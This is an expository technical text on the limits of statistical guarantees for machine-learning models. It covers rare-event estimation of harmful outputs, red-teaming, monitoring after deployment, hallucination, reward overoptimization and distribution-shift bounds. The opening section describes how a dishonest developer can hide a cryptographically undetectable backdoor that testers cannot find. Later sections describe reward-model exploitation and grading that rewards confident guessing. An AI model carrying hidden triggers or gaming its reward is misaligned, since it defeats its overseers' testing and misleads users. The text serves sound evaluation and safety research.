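A large enough random sample would eventually include the failures considered so far. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a model can have failures that no feasible sample would reveal. They consider a malicious developer who trains a model for someone else and hides a *backdoor*, a secret way to change the model's output by altering the input.

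Their general method uses a *digital signature*, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, so someone with the key can make it fail at will. A tester without the key has practically no chance of finding such an input by luck, and finding one deliberately would require breaking the signature scheme. The model therefore has practically the same test error with the backdoor as without it. It also gets the same certificate, which is correct in both cases because inputs with a valid signature have almost no probability under D.

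This method works for any model if testers can only run the model on inputs of their choice. For certain training algorithms, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with the model's parameters and training data. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions. They also require a dishonest developer, so they do not suggest that ordinary training produces such backdoors. Not all planted backdoors have this protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) takes the view in its title that backdoors planted through corrupted training data lack it.

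### Searching for the ways a model can fail

Random testing treats the model as a black box. To estimate the probability of failures too rare to sample, researchers have to assume something about how those failures arise.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied Transformers with one to four layers. They drew random inputs from eight artificial distributions and measured how often a particular token was the model's top prediction. For each distribution, they ran the models on 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They tested whether various methods could estimate these probabilities using only about 65,000 runs of the model.

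The best methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event more common than it is under the real distribution p. Each input x that triggers the event (a hit) gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), and every other input gets a weight of zero. The expected weight is then the event's true probability. For example, if an event has a probability of one in a million under p and one in ten under q, hits have an average weight of 1/100,000, and a few hundred samples can give a good estimate.

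This assumes that q covers all the important ways the event can happen. Suppose the event happens in one way with probability one in a billion and in another with probability one in a million, and q makes only the rarer way more common. The estimates will settle near one in a billion and vary little between runs, but the true probability is about a thousand times higher.

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling did better than the alternatives, but the search often failed for the rarest tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the tests and found that many of the estimates for these tokens were exactly zero. They also note that Wu and Hilton adjusted their raw estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application.

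Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to harmful answers from larger models. To show how much a single test can miss, they first gave five models 313 harmful requests and had another model judge the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one deterministic answer each (percent) | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 (percent) |
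|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Mistakes by the judge could account for part of the increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63 percent of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues estimated the probabilities with fewer samples by changing each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighting the results to correct for the change. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer. The method requires the altered model to fail in the same ways as the original, and the judge to recognize the failures. The agreement supports the method for probabilities down to about one in 10,000,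 but 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check lower estimates.

The probabilities also depended heavily on wording. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 percent after a harmless-looking paraphrase. So a low probability for one wording of a request is little evidence that the probability will be low for the next user's wording.

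Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained a copy of the model to make the rare event more likely. They penalized the copy for moving too far from the original, so that it would not concentrate on a few easy ways of producing the event. They mostly estimated the probability that a particular token would appear in a short text, because the model's next-token probabilities provide an accurate answer to compare with. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in 10 million, 95 percent of repeated estimates, each using 128 samples after training, fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events. With training included, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling on such events.

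This is a large improvement, but it depends on a training signal that points towards the event. Such a signal is easy to write for a single token but much harder to write for an agent's decision to delete important data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can't recover ways of failing that the signal misses. Their reliability measure can also look good when the samples miss an important part of the event.

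Developers also search for failures without estimating their probability, a practice called *red-teaming*. Finding no failures proves little unless the search was exhaustive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare to matter in use and miss others because it did not test the inputs that trigger them.

### Calculating a probability without finding a failure

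It can be easy to estimate an event's probability but practically impossible to find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody knows how to find an input that produces a given string, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the string's probability.

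They tried a similar idea on their Transformers. They split the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and recombined the parts in every possible way, which turned n samples into n² artificial ones. This treats the parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The method was less accurate than importance sampling, and Parulekar and Liu found that it overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

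Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more likely steps. An event with probability one in a billion, for example, could be split into nine successive steps, each with probability one in ten. At each step, they keep the simulated activity that comes closest to producing the token and generate more like it. They assume that a simple mathematical distribution describes the model's internal activity, including its extremes. Their estimates were less biased than the earlier ones but more scattered from token to token. The simulated activity may not correspond to any real input, and they say that their estimates are not certified bounds.

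In some cases, a calculation can replace sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied fully connected networks with random parameters and normally distributed inputs. They calculated how each layer changes the input distribution's averages, correlations and higher-order statistics. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. The estimates were typically off by less than 30 percent, even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which 5,695 samples would almost certainly miss.

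The assumption that the parameters are random holds only before training. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem and suggest separating the structure that training creates from the randomness that remains. If this works, developers could train a model to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in its training data.

### Forecasting from the extreme tail

Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each of a few hundred or thousand test prompts is to produce a harmful output, then forecast that probability for the worst prompt in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the harmful-output probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. A result from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n when n is large. They fit this power law to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it to larger n.

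For example, suppose that Q is 10⁻⁸ for n = 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for n = 1,000. The exponent halves when n grows tenfold, so the forecast for Q is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts could therefore be used to forecast a harmful output in wider use, even if the test itself produced none.

The main experiments used requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, made from 100 to 1,000 test prompts, were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. They were too low, the more dangerous error, 34 percent of the time. For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled full answers, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75 percent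 of cases whether some prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Angell and colleagues also made accurate forecasts of this type, using their estimates for full answers. But they split 25 paraphrases of each request at random between the test set and the larger set, so most of the "unseen" prompts had paraphrases in the test set.

The forecasts assume that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the tested prompts and that future prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments support the first assumption over at most three orders of magnitude, slightly less than the gap between a million tests and a week of 1.2 billion requests. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the distribution. A backdoor would violate the first assumption. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger and the model behaves normally on the others, the highest probabilities among 1,000 prompts do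 not reveal the backdoor.

### Evidence from monitored use

Supporters of wider deployment reply that testing can continue after release. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that widely used driverless cars would travel more miles, learn faster and become safer sooner. A chatbot that receives 1.2 billion requests a week would likewise provide far more evidence than any test before release.

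This reply is right about the amount of evidence. After one week with no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than 2.5 per billion. At that rate, the following week could still contain three failures. The same holds for any period, so a year without failures leaves open up to three in the next year of equal use. A service can therefore reach a very low certified failure rate, but only by exposing users to the risk on a correspondingly large scale.

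The calculation also requires the monitors to notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles, and if they never notice a certain type of failure, a clean record puts no limit on how often that type occurs. Retraining the model restarts the count, unless the developer can show that the new version fails no more often than the old one.

Monitoring can still limit the damage. At 3,600 failures a week, or about one every three minutes, a developer who noticed the first failure and withdrew the model a day later would prevent most of that week's failures, but about 500 would already have happened. That many may be acceptable in low-stakes settings, where people can repair each failure, but not in high-stakes ones, where a single failure is a disaster.

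Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest estimated probability of a harmful output among real prompts to get a warning before the first failure. As prompts accumulate, the developer can update the forecast and extend it only a short way ahead, which makes the assumption about the tail easier to satisfy. This works when the probability of failure rises gradually across prompts, but it would give no warning of a backdoor.

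## The gap between the loss that is bounded and the property that is wanted

A model can have a low certified loss and still fail often if the loss does not count those failures. To bring truthfulness into a theorem, for example, someone must first record it as a label or a rating, or else use ordinary text and hope that most of it is true. Training then minimizes a loss computed from that data, and the theorem bounds that loss or a related one.

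| Wanted property | What people record | What training minimizes | What a bound might limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Text that people wrote | Log loss on the text | Log loss on similar text |
| Harmless answers | Raters' choices between pairs of answers | Error in predicting those choices | The same error on similar pairs |
| A working program | Results of a set of tests | The number of failed tests | The rate of failed tests on similar tasks |

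The first loss of information comes with the record. A program can pass every test and still crash on an input that nobody tried, and raters can approve a persuasive answer that is false. If someone can measure how often this happens, the gap is easy to include in the certificate. A bad answer either gets a bad rating or slips past the rater, so

P[answer is bad] ≤ P[rater marks it bad] + P[rater approves a bad answer]

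With a certified 4.2 percent for the first term and 5 percent for the second, at most 9.2 percent of answers are bad. But the second term depends on the model's answers, which training can change.

### Surrogate losses and proxies

Gradient descent cannot minimize the 0–1 loss, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every predicted label, and so the loss, unchanged. Training therefore uses a smoother substitute. Here, a *surrogate loss* is a substitute with a proved link to the target, and a *proxy* is one without such a link.

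The log loss is a surrogate for the 0–1 loss. If the cat classifier gives probability q to the correct label, it can be wrong only when q is at most one half, and then its log loss is at least 1 bit. The error rate is therefore at most the average log loss in bits, so a certificate of 0.1 bits implies an error rate of at most 10 percent.

A classifier that reaches the lowest possible average log loss also reaches the lowest possible error rate. Suppose that 70 percent of the photographs with a certain kind of blur show a cat. The average log loss on them is lowest when the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. It then answers "cat", which is also the answer with the fewest errors. Statisticians call a loss *classification-calibrated* if minimizing it leads to the fewest possible errors under every distribution. For the log loss, if the average is within x nats of its lowest possible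 value, the error rate is within √(2x) of its lowest possible value. An excess of 0.0002 nats therefore puts the error rate at most 2 percentage points above its minimum.

Both links end at the labels. For a language model, the label is the next token that somebody wrote, and how often people write something doesn't always match how often it is true. Wagner and Abend mention that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely state the colour of a yellow one. A model that learned this habit perfectly would have an excellent log loss and still tend to call bananas green, so log loss is only a proxy for truth.

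### Why good prediction can produce false statements

Cleaner data would not remove the problem. Kalai and Vempala assume i.i.d. documents that contain no false statements, and prove that a *calibrated* model must still generate false statements in some cases. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. For a language model, they require that statements the model generates with a given probability each make up, on average, that share of real text.

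The result concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. Many such facts are missing from any training set. A classical estimate, due to Good and Turing, puts the probability that the next fact is a new one close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. A calibrated model has to give new statements about this much probability in total. It has no way to tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. With probability at least 99 percent over the training set,

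hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of documents. The bound assumes that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. If half of all posts about lunches appear once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes.

A model with a lower log loss can state more falsehoods. Suppose a text is about to give the birthday of someone who appears nowhere in the training data. The model with the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over 365 dates, for a loss of 8.5 bits. When it generates text, it states a wrong date 364 times out of 365. Another model gives 99 percent of the probability to "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over the dates. It states a wrong date less than 1 percent of the time, but its loss on the real text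 is 15.2 bits. A certificate for log loss would favour the first model.

Kalai and Vempala stress that hallucination is not inevitable. Later training can reduce it by making the model less calibrated, and their argument gives no reason to expect false statements about arithmetic, or about books and articles that the training data mention many times.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to errors of any kind by comparing generation with classification. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. Draw a text from the valid training distribution half of the time and uniformly from E otherwise. To classify it, call it valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

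error rate of the model ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the texts above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after ordinary pretraining.

The proof counts two types of misclassification. Each erroneous text that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the classification task, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The valid texts that the classifier rejects have a total probability under the training distribution that is at most δ more than the model's total probability for all rejected texts. Valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E| to the model's total, because each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest of that total is errors by the model. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

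No classifier can do much better than guessing on birthdays missing from the data, so the misclassification rate is close to one half and the model's error rate is close to one. This lower bound on errors is compatible with the guarantees from learning theory because the two concern different losses.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, often to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still produce falsehoods after this stage because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

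Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions reliably and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to guess, it scores 70 and makes no false statements. If it guesses, it averages a score of 77.5 and makes 22.5 false statements. A correct certificate for the 0–1 loss on this test would therefore favor guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), many of the most cited tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

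Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes scoring a correct answer +1, an expression of uncertainty 0 and an error some negative number. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the guesser's average falls to 55 while the cautious model's stays at 70. With a penalty of k, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(k + 1), so the choice of k sets the required confidence.

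Models express some uncertainty, but it is a poor guide to their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 percent of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for unhedged answers. These results fit the explanation based on grading but don't test it, because the experiment did not vary how developers had graded the models.

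### Optimizing a learned reward

For properties such as harmlessness, developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high predicted ratings. A generalization bound can certify that the reward model's average error is small on answers like those it was trained on. It gives little assurance about the answers the language model produces after reinforcement learning, because that training favors answers with high predicted ratings, including those the reward model overrates.

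Suppose a language model's answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. For 999 answers in 1,000, the reward model gives a score equal to the answer's true quality. The other is a fluent fabrication with a true quality of 0 and a score of 1, so the average error is 0.001. The system then writes n answers independently and shows the user the one with the highest score.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality |
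|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Optimization improves quality at first, but beyond 31 answers the quality falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call *reward overoptimization*. The *regret* is the quality lost compared with the best possible choice. With 10,000 answers, the regret is almost 1, the worst possible value, although the reward model's certified error has not changed.

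Mild optimization still has a guarantee. The chosen answer is one of the n, so its error is at most the sum of their errors. If the average error is ε, the expected error of the chosen answer is at most nε. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.01 for n = 10, but it is 1, and so vacuous, for n = 1,000.

Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, since it can make a rare answer arbitrarily common. Ruling out a large regret for every possible result of training would require an average error smaller than the probability of any single answer that training might find. A particular answer of several hundred words may have a probability far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and no realistic sample is large enough to certify an error that small.

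As Wagner and Abend note, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. If the penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by a weight β, the optimal model gives each answer its original probability times exp(score/β), up to a constant. In the example, β = 0.05 keeps fabrications to about 2 percent of answers and gives an average quality of 0.93. At β = 0.001, half of the answers are fabrications. The right weight depends on how common the reward model's worst errors are, and that can't be determined from its average error.

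These errors can be systematic. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes how reward models learn raters' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. Optimizing for such a reward can favour confident falsehoods, much as 0–1 grading does.

### What a low log loss measures

The meaning of log loss is disputed even when it is used to measure a model's abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for comparing developers' models by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average log loss in nats. Pachocki wants the measure to inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed, held-out set of OpenAI's own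 code.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied the next month in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which describes the proposal as a set of common limits on loss and other measures. A developer would not cross these limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Under this proposal, a low loss is a reason for caution because it indicates a powerful model. A generalization bound on log loss proves that the loss is low, so it could support a claim that a model is capable, but a capable model may be safe or dangerous.

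Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it through their choice of training and test format, and limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. The summary also gives these figures for OpenAI's models.

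| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3. Lorica (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that nearly all the progress in that time came from later stages of training.

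By contrast, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, remarks on how well a measure of next-token prediction still tracks perceived performance. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate gains from lower perplexity from other gains, using 19 reasoning models with public weights. A model's perplexity before later training, together with its release date, predicted its capability index well. At a fixed perplexity, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the yearly rise of 13.3 points for the best open models. It is uncertain whether this holds for the leading closed models.

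Ivanov also gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to text that occurs, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

Part of the disagreement comes from the way tests turn probabilities into scores. The machine learning researcher Rylan Schaeffer and his collaborators found that the log probability of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question correlates strongly with pretraining compute, but accuracy correlates less strongly. Accuracy also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.1 gets the question right if every other option has 0.05, and wrong if one of them has 0.2. The log loss is the same in both cases.

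### Bounding the property directly

A developer can avoid much of this problem by certifying a loss other than the training loss. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so the developer can train on log loss, freeze the model, and then certify whatever score comes closest to the property people want.

For example, suppose testers grade 10,000 fresh answers using Vempala's scoring with a penalty of 1, and the average score is 0.55. Scores range from −1 to 1, which doubles the usual margin of 1.2 points, so the model's true average is at least about 0.53 with 95 percent confidence. Unlike any bound on log loss, this certificate explicitly penalizes false statements.

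Testers can also check the graders. Suppose experts re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no bad ones that the graders passed. By the rule of three, at most 0.3 percent of all answers are bad but pass the grading. If the certified limit on answers that fail the grading is 4.2 percent, then at most 4.5 percent of answers are bad, with 90 percent confidence that both limits hold.

But the limit now depends on what the experts can check. They can look up a birthday in a public record and have a computer check every step of a formal proof. When they judge whether a large program is secure or a long medical report is sound, they may miss the same flaws as the graders, and a larger sample would only measure their verdicts more precisely. Honesty is even harder to score. Kalai and Vempala distinguish it from factual accuracy, since a model that contradicts its training data may be said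 to lie whether or not its statement is true. Checking answers against the facts therefore doesn't settle whether a model is honest.

A developer who then optimizes the model against the certified score also has to repeat the checks on the new answers. In the reward example, experts checking the original answers would find one fabrication in 1,000. Once the system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, 63 percent of the answers users see are fabricated.

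## Guarantees when test data come from a different distribution

Some theorems bound a model's error on a distribution other than the one its training data came from. Each requires either data from the new distribution or an assumption that the training data cannot confirm.

### Two simple bounds

Let D be the distribution behind the certificate, D′ the new one, and R′(f) the true risk of f under D′. The *total variation distance* TV(D, D′) is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any single event. One such event is that f mislabels a photograph. It has probability R(f) under D and R′(f) under D′, so

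R′(f) ≤ R(f) + TV(D, D′)

In the earlier example of a new app that supplies 5 percent of next week's prompts, the distance is 0.05, so the certified limit rises from 3.3 to 8.3 percent.

The other bound applies if no photograph, together with its label, is more than M times likelier under D′ than under D. The error rate is the total probability of the photographs that f mislabels. None of these probabilities grows by more than a factor of M, so

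R′(f) ≤ M · R(f)

For example, if one photograph in 1,000 under D shows a night scene, and D′ consists of only those photographs, M is 1,000. The lowest PAC-Bayes certificate possible with 60,000 examples, 0.015 percent, then allows a nighttime error rate of up to 15 percent. The total variation bound is useless here, because the distance is 0.999. It is the more useful bound for the new app, where M is infinite because D gives the app's prompts no probability.

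The factor M also cancels the advantage of a large sample. To certify a nighttime error rate of at most 1 percent in this way, testers must certify an overall rate of at most 0.001 percent, which by the rule of three takes 300,000 photographs without an error. About 300 of these would be night photographs, and testing on 300 night photographs alone without an error would give the same limit of 1 percent.

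If D′ lies entirely outside the support of D, the total variation distance is 1 and M is infinite, so both bounds are vacuous. This is unavoidable because the sample is the same whether the new photographs have their usual labels or the opposite ones.

Total variation also cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, as Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For example, if D and D′ each cover a trillion photographs evenly, a sample of 10,000 photographs from D and another 10,000 from D′ will almost certainly have none in common, whether the distributions are identical or do not overlap at all.

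### A distance that unlabelled data can measure

Ben-David and colleagues therefore used a distance that depends on the hypothesis class H. Take two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree under D with how often they disagree under D′. The largest difference over all such pairs is the *discrepancy*, disc(D, D′). For every f in H,

R′(f) ≤ R(f) + disc(D, D′) + λ

An ordinary certificate bounds R(f). Estimating the discrepancy requires photographs from both distributions but no labels, and the estimates converge to the true value if H has a finite VC dimension. The last term, λ, is the sum of the true risks under D and D′ of the *best joint predictor* h\*, the classifier in H for which that sum is lowest.

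The proof compares f with h\*. Under D′, f can be wrong only if h\* is wrong, which has probability R′(h\*), or if the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most disc(D, D′) higher under D′ than under D. Under D, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which has probability at most R(f) + R(h\*). Adding these terms gives the bound, since R(h\*) + R′(h\*) is λ.

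*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) notes that estimating λ generally requires labels from D′. Anyone who had those labels could test f on them directly. Stavropoulos improves the bound by training a predictor for which the R(f) term disappears, apart from a small allowance, but the bound still includes λ.

The discrepancy is also a problem for large networks. A class flexible enough to fit random labels probably contains two networks that agree on every daytime photograph and disagree on every nighttime one. The discrepancy between day and night is then 1, and the bound is vacuous even if λ is close to zero. A smaller class has a smaller discrepancy, but it may not contain any classifier that is accurate on both kinds of photograph, and then λ is large.

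Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25 published bounds for this problem. Twenty-two contain a term that cannot be calculated from observed data, and none of the original papers computed the whole bound. They then calculated four bounds for neural networks on two tasks, one using digit images and the other X-rays. All four were vacuous without priors learned from part of the training data.

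With learned priors, the tightest bound Breitholtz and Johansson could compute from the available data gives more weight to training images that are more likely under D′. It requires *overlap*, meaning that D′ stays within the support of D, and *covariate shift*, meaning that each image has the same label probabilities under both distributions. They chose tasks that met both conditions, but they note that covariate shift cannot be verified statistically.

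### Why the extra terms are necessary

A small λ and a small discrepancy are together enough for an algorithm to succeed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that neither alone is enough in general, whatever the algorithm, even if covariate shift holds. For any learner without labels from D′, and any sample sizes, there is some labelling of the new inputs for which the learner has at least a 50 percent chance of an error rate of 50 percent or more.

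An example with 2,000 points in a row shows why a small discrepancy is not enough. D is uniform over the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and D′ is uniform over the even-numbered points. The rules in H output 1 to the left of some threshold and 0 to the right. Any two of them disagree on a run of consecutive points, where the counts of odd- and even-numbered points differ by at most one, so the discrepancy is only 0.001.

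The even points could all be labeled 0 or all be labeled 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no point belongs to both distributions. The learner receives the same data either way, so its error rate is at least 50 percent in one of the cases. λ is 0 in one case and almost 1 in the other, but the learner can't determine which without labels for even points.

The same paper warns against relying on reweighting. It describes two tasks with the same training data and the same unlabelled inputs from D′. Reweighting the training data to resemble D′ reduces the error rate from nearly 100 percent to nearly zero in one task, but raises it from nearly zero to nearly 100 percent in the other.

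Stronger assumptions make learning possible, but Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. However, most of these can be unlabelled examples from D′, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

### A bound with one plausible assumption

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) accept that some assumption is unavoidable and look for one that usually holds. They train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with a network on inputs from D and disagree with it on unlabelled inputs from D′. They assume that the network's error rate rises from D to D′ by no more than its disagreement with the critic does.

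Suppose the network has an error rate of 4 percent under D and disagrees with the critic on 2 percent of inputs from D and 20 percent from D′. The limit on its error rate under D′ is then 4 + (20 − 2) = 22 percent, plus a margin for sampling error. With 10,000 examples from each distribution, the margin is about 2.7 points at 95 percent confidence.

The bound almost always held on a wide range of image benchmarks and was usually informative. This is good evidence for similar shifts. But Rosenfeld and Garg point out that their assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error, so checking it for a new shift requires labels from D′. The result also depends on how well the critic is trained. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a critic that finds too little disagreement makes the bound look tighter and can make it false.

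### Certificates that depend on a test of the new inputs

Another approach is to issue a certificate only if the new inputs pass a test. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled examples from D and unlabelled ones from D′. It either rejects D′ or accepts it and outputs a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ each, it must meet two conditions:

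- soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate under D′ is at most ε
- completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under D and D′, it accepts

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always rejecting.

One of their methods is easy to picture in two dimensions. Suppose a line through the origin separates the two labels, and the training data determine its direction to within one degree. The lines that remain possible agree on every point outside two narrow wedges. The learner counts how many unlabelled points from D′ fall in the wedges. If about 1 percent do, any of these lines has an error rate of about 1 percent or less under D′, but if most do, the learner rejects.

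Because it uses unlabelled data, this method needs no assumption about where the new inputs lie, and it can certify predictions on points far from all the training data. It does assume that one line gives the correct labels under both D and D′. If no classifier in the class does so, the guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

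An algorithm can reject test data on which the classifier would do well. According to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), the original algorithms could reject after a very small shift, and the paper develops versions that tolerate some shift.

When only some inputs in a data set are unfamiliar, rejecting the whole set also discards the familiar ones. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn an efficient learner that rejects whole data sets into one that declines individual inputs, provided the original learner works for every training distribution. However, the result also implies that learners that work for every training distribution are probably too slow even for simple classes, so practical methods have to assume something about D.

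*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this type for neural networks. The algorithms require training inputs that rarely take extreme values, and their error bound still includes λ. They learn by fitting polynomials rather than by training a network with gradient descent, so they do not certify already-trained networks.

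### From short strings to longer ones

Theorems about *length generalization* can guarantee correct behaviour outside the support of the training data, without any data from the new distribution. They concern learners that train on short strings and must process longer ones.

The simplest case is a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to its final state. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) shows that if an automaton with c states produces the labels, the labels of all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols determine the labels of every longer string. For example, an automaton needs two states to check whether a string of a's and b's has an even number of a's, so someone who knows that two states are enough can identify this rule from the labels of the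 seven strings of at most two symbols. For ten states, it takes the labels of all 524,287 strings of up to 18 symbols.

This follows from grouping the 2c states of two automata with c states each. For each k, two states are in the same group if they accept the same strings of up to k more symbols. For k = 0 there are at most two groups, accepting and rejecting. Each time k increases by one, either some group splits or the grouping never changes again. There can be at most 2c groups, so splitting ends by k = 2c − 2. If the two starting states are still in the same group at that point, the automata agree on every string.

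The labels could still reverse after 18 symbols, but an automaton with ten states cannot produce such labels because it would have to count to 18. The assumption about the number of states therefore rules out a reversal that could otherwise be ruled out only with data from longer strings.

Similar theorems for Transformers compare a network that represents the correct rule with one that a learner has found. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) take any long string and construct a short one on which each network behaves almost as it does on the long one. If the networks agree on all short strings, they must therefore nearly agree on long ones. The proof covers idealized Transformers with one or two layers that use a token's position only in restricted ways.

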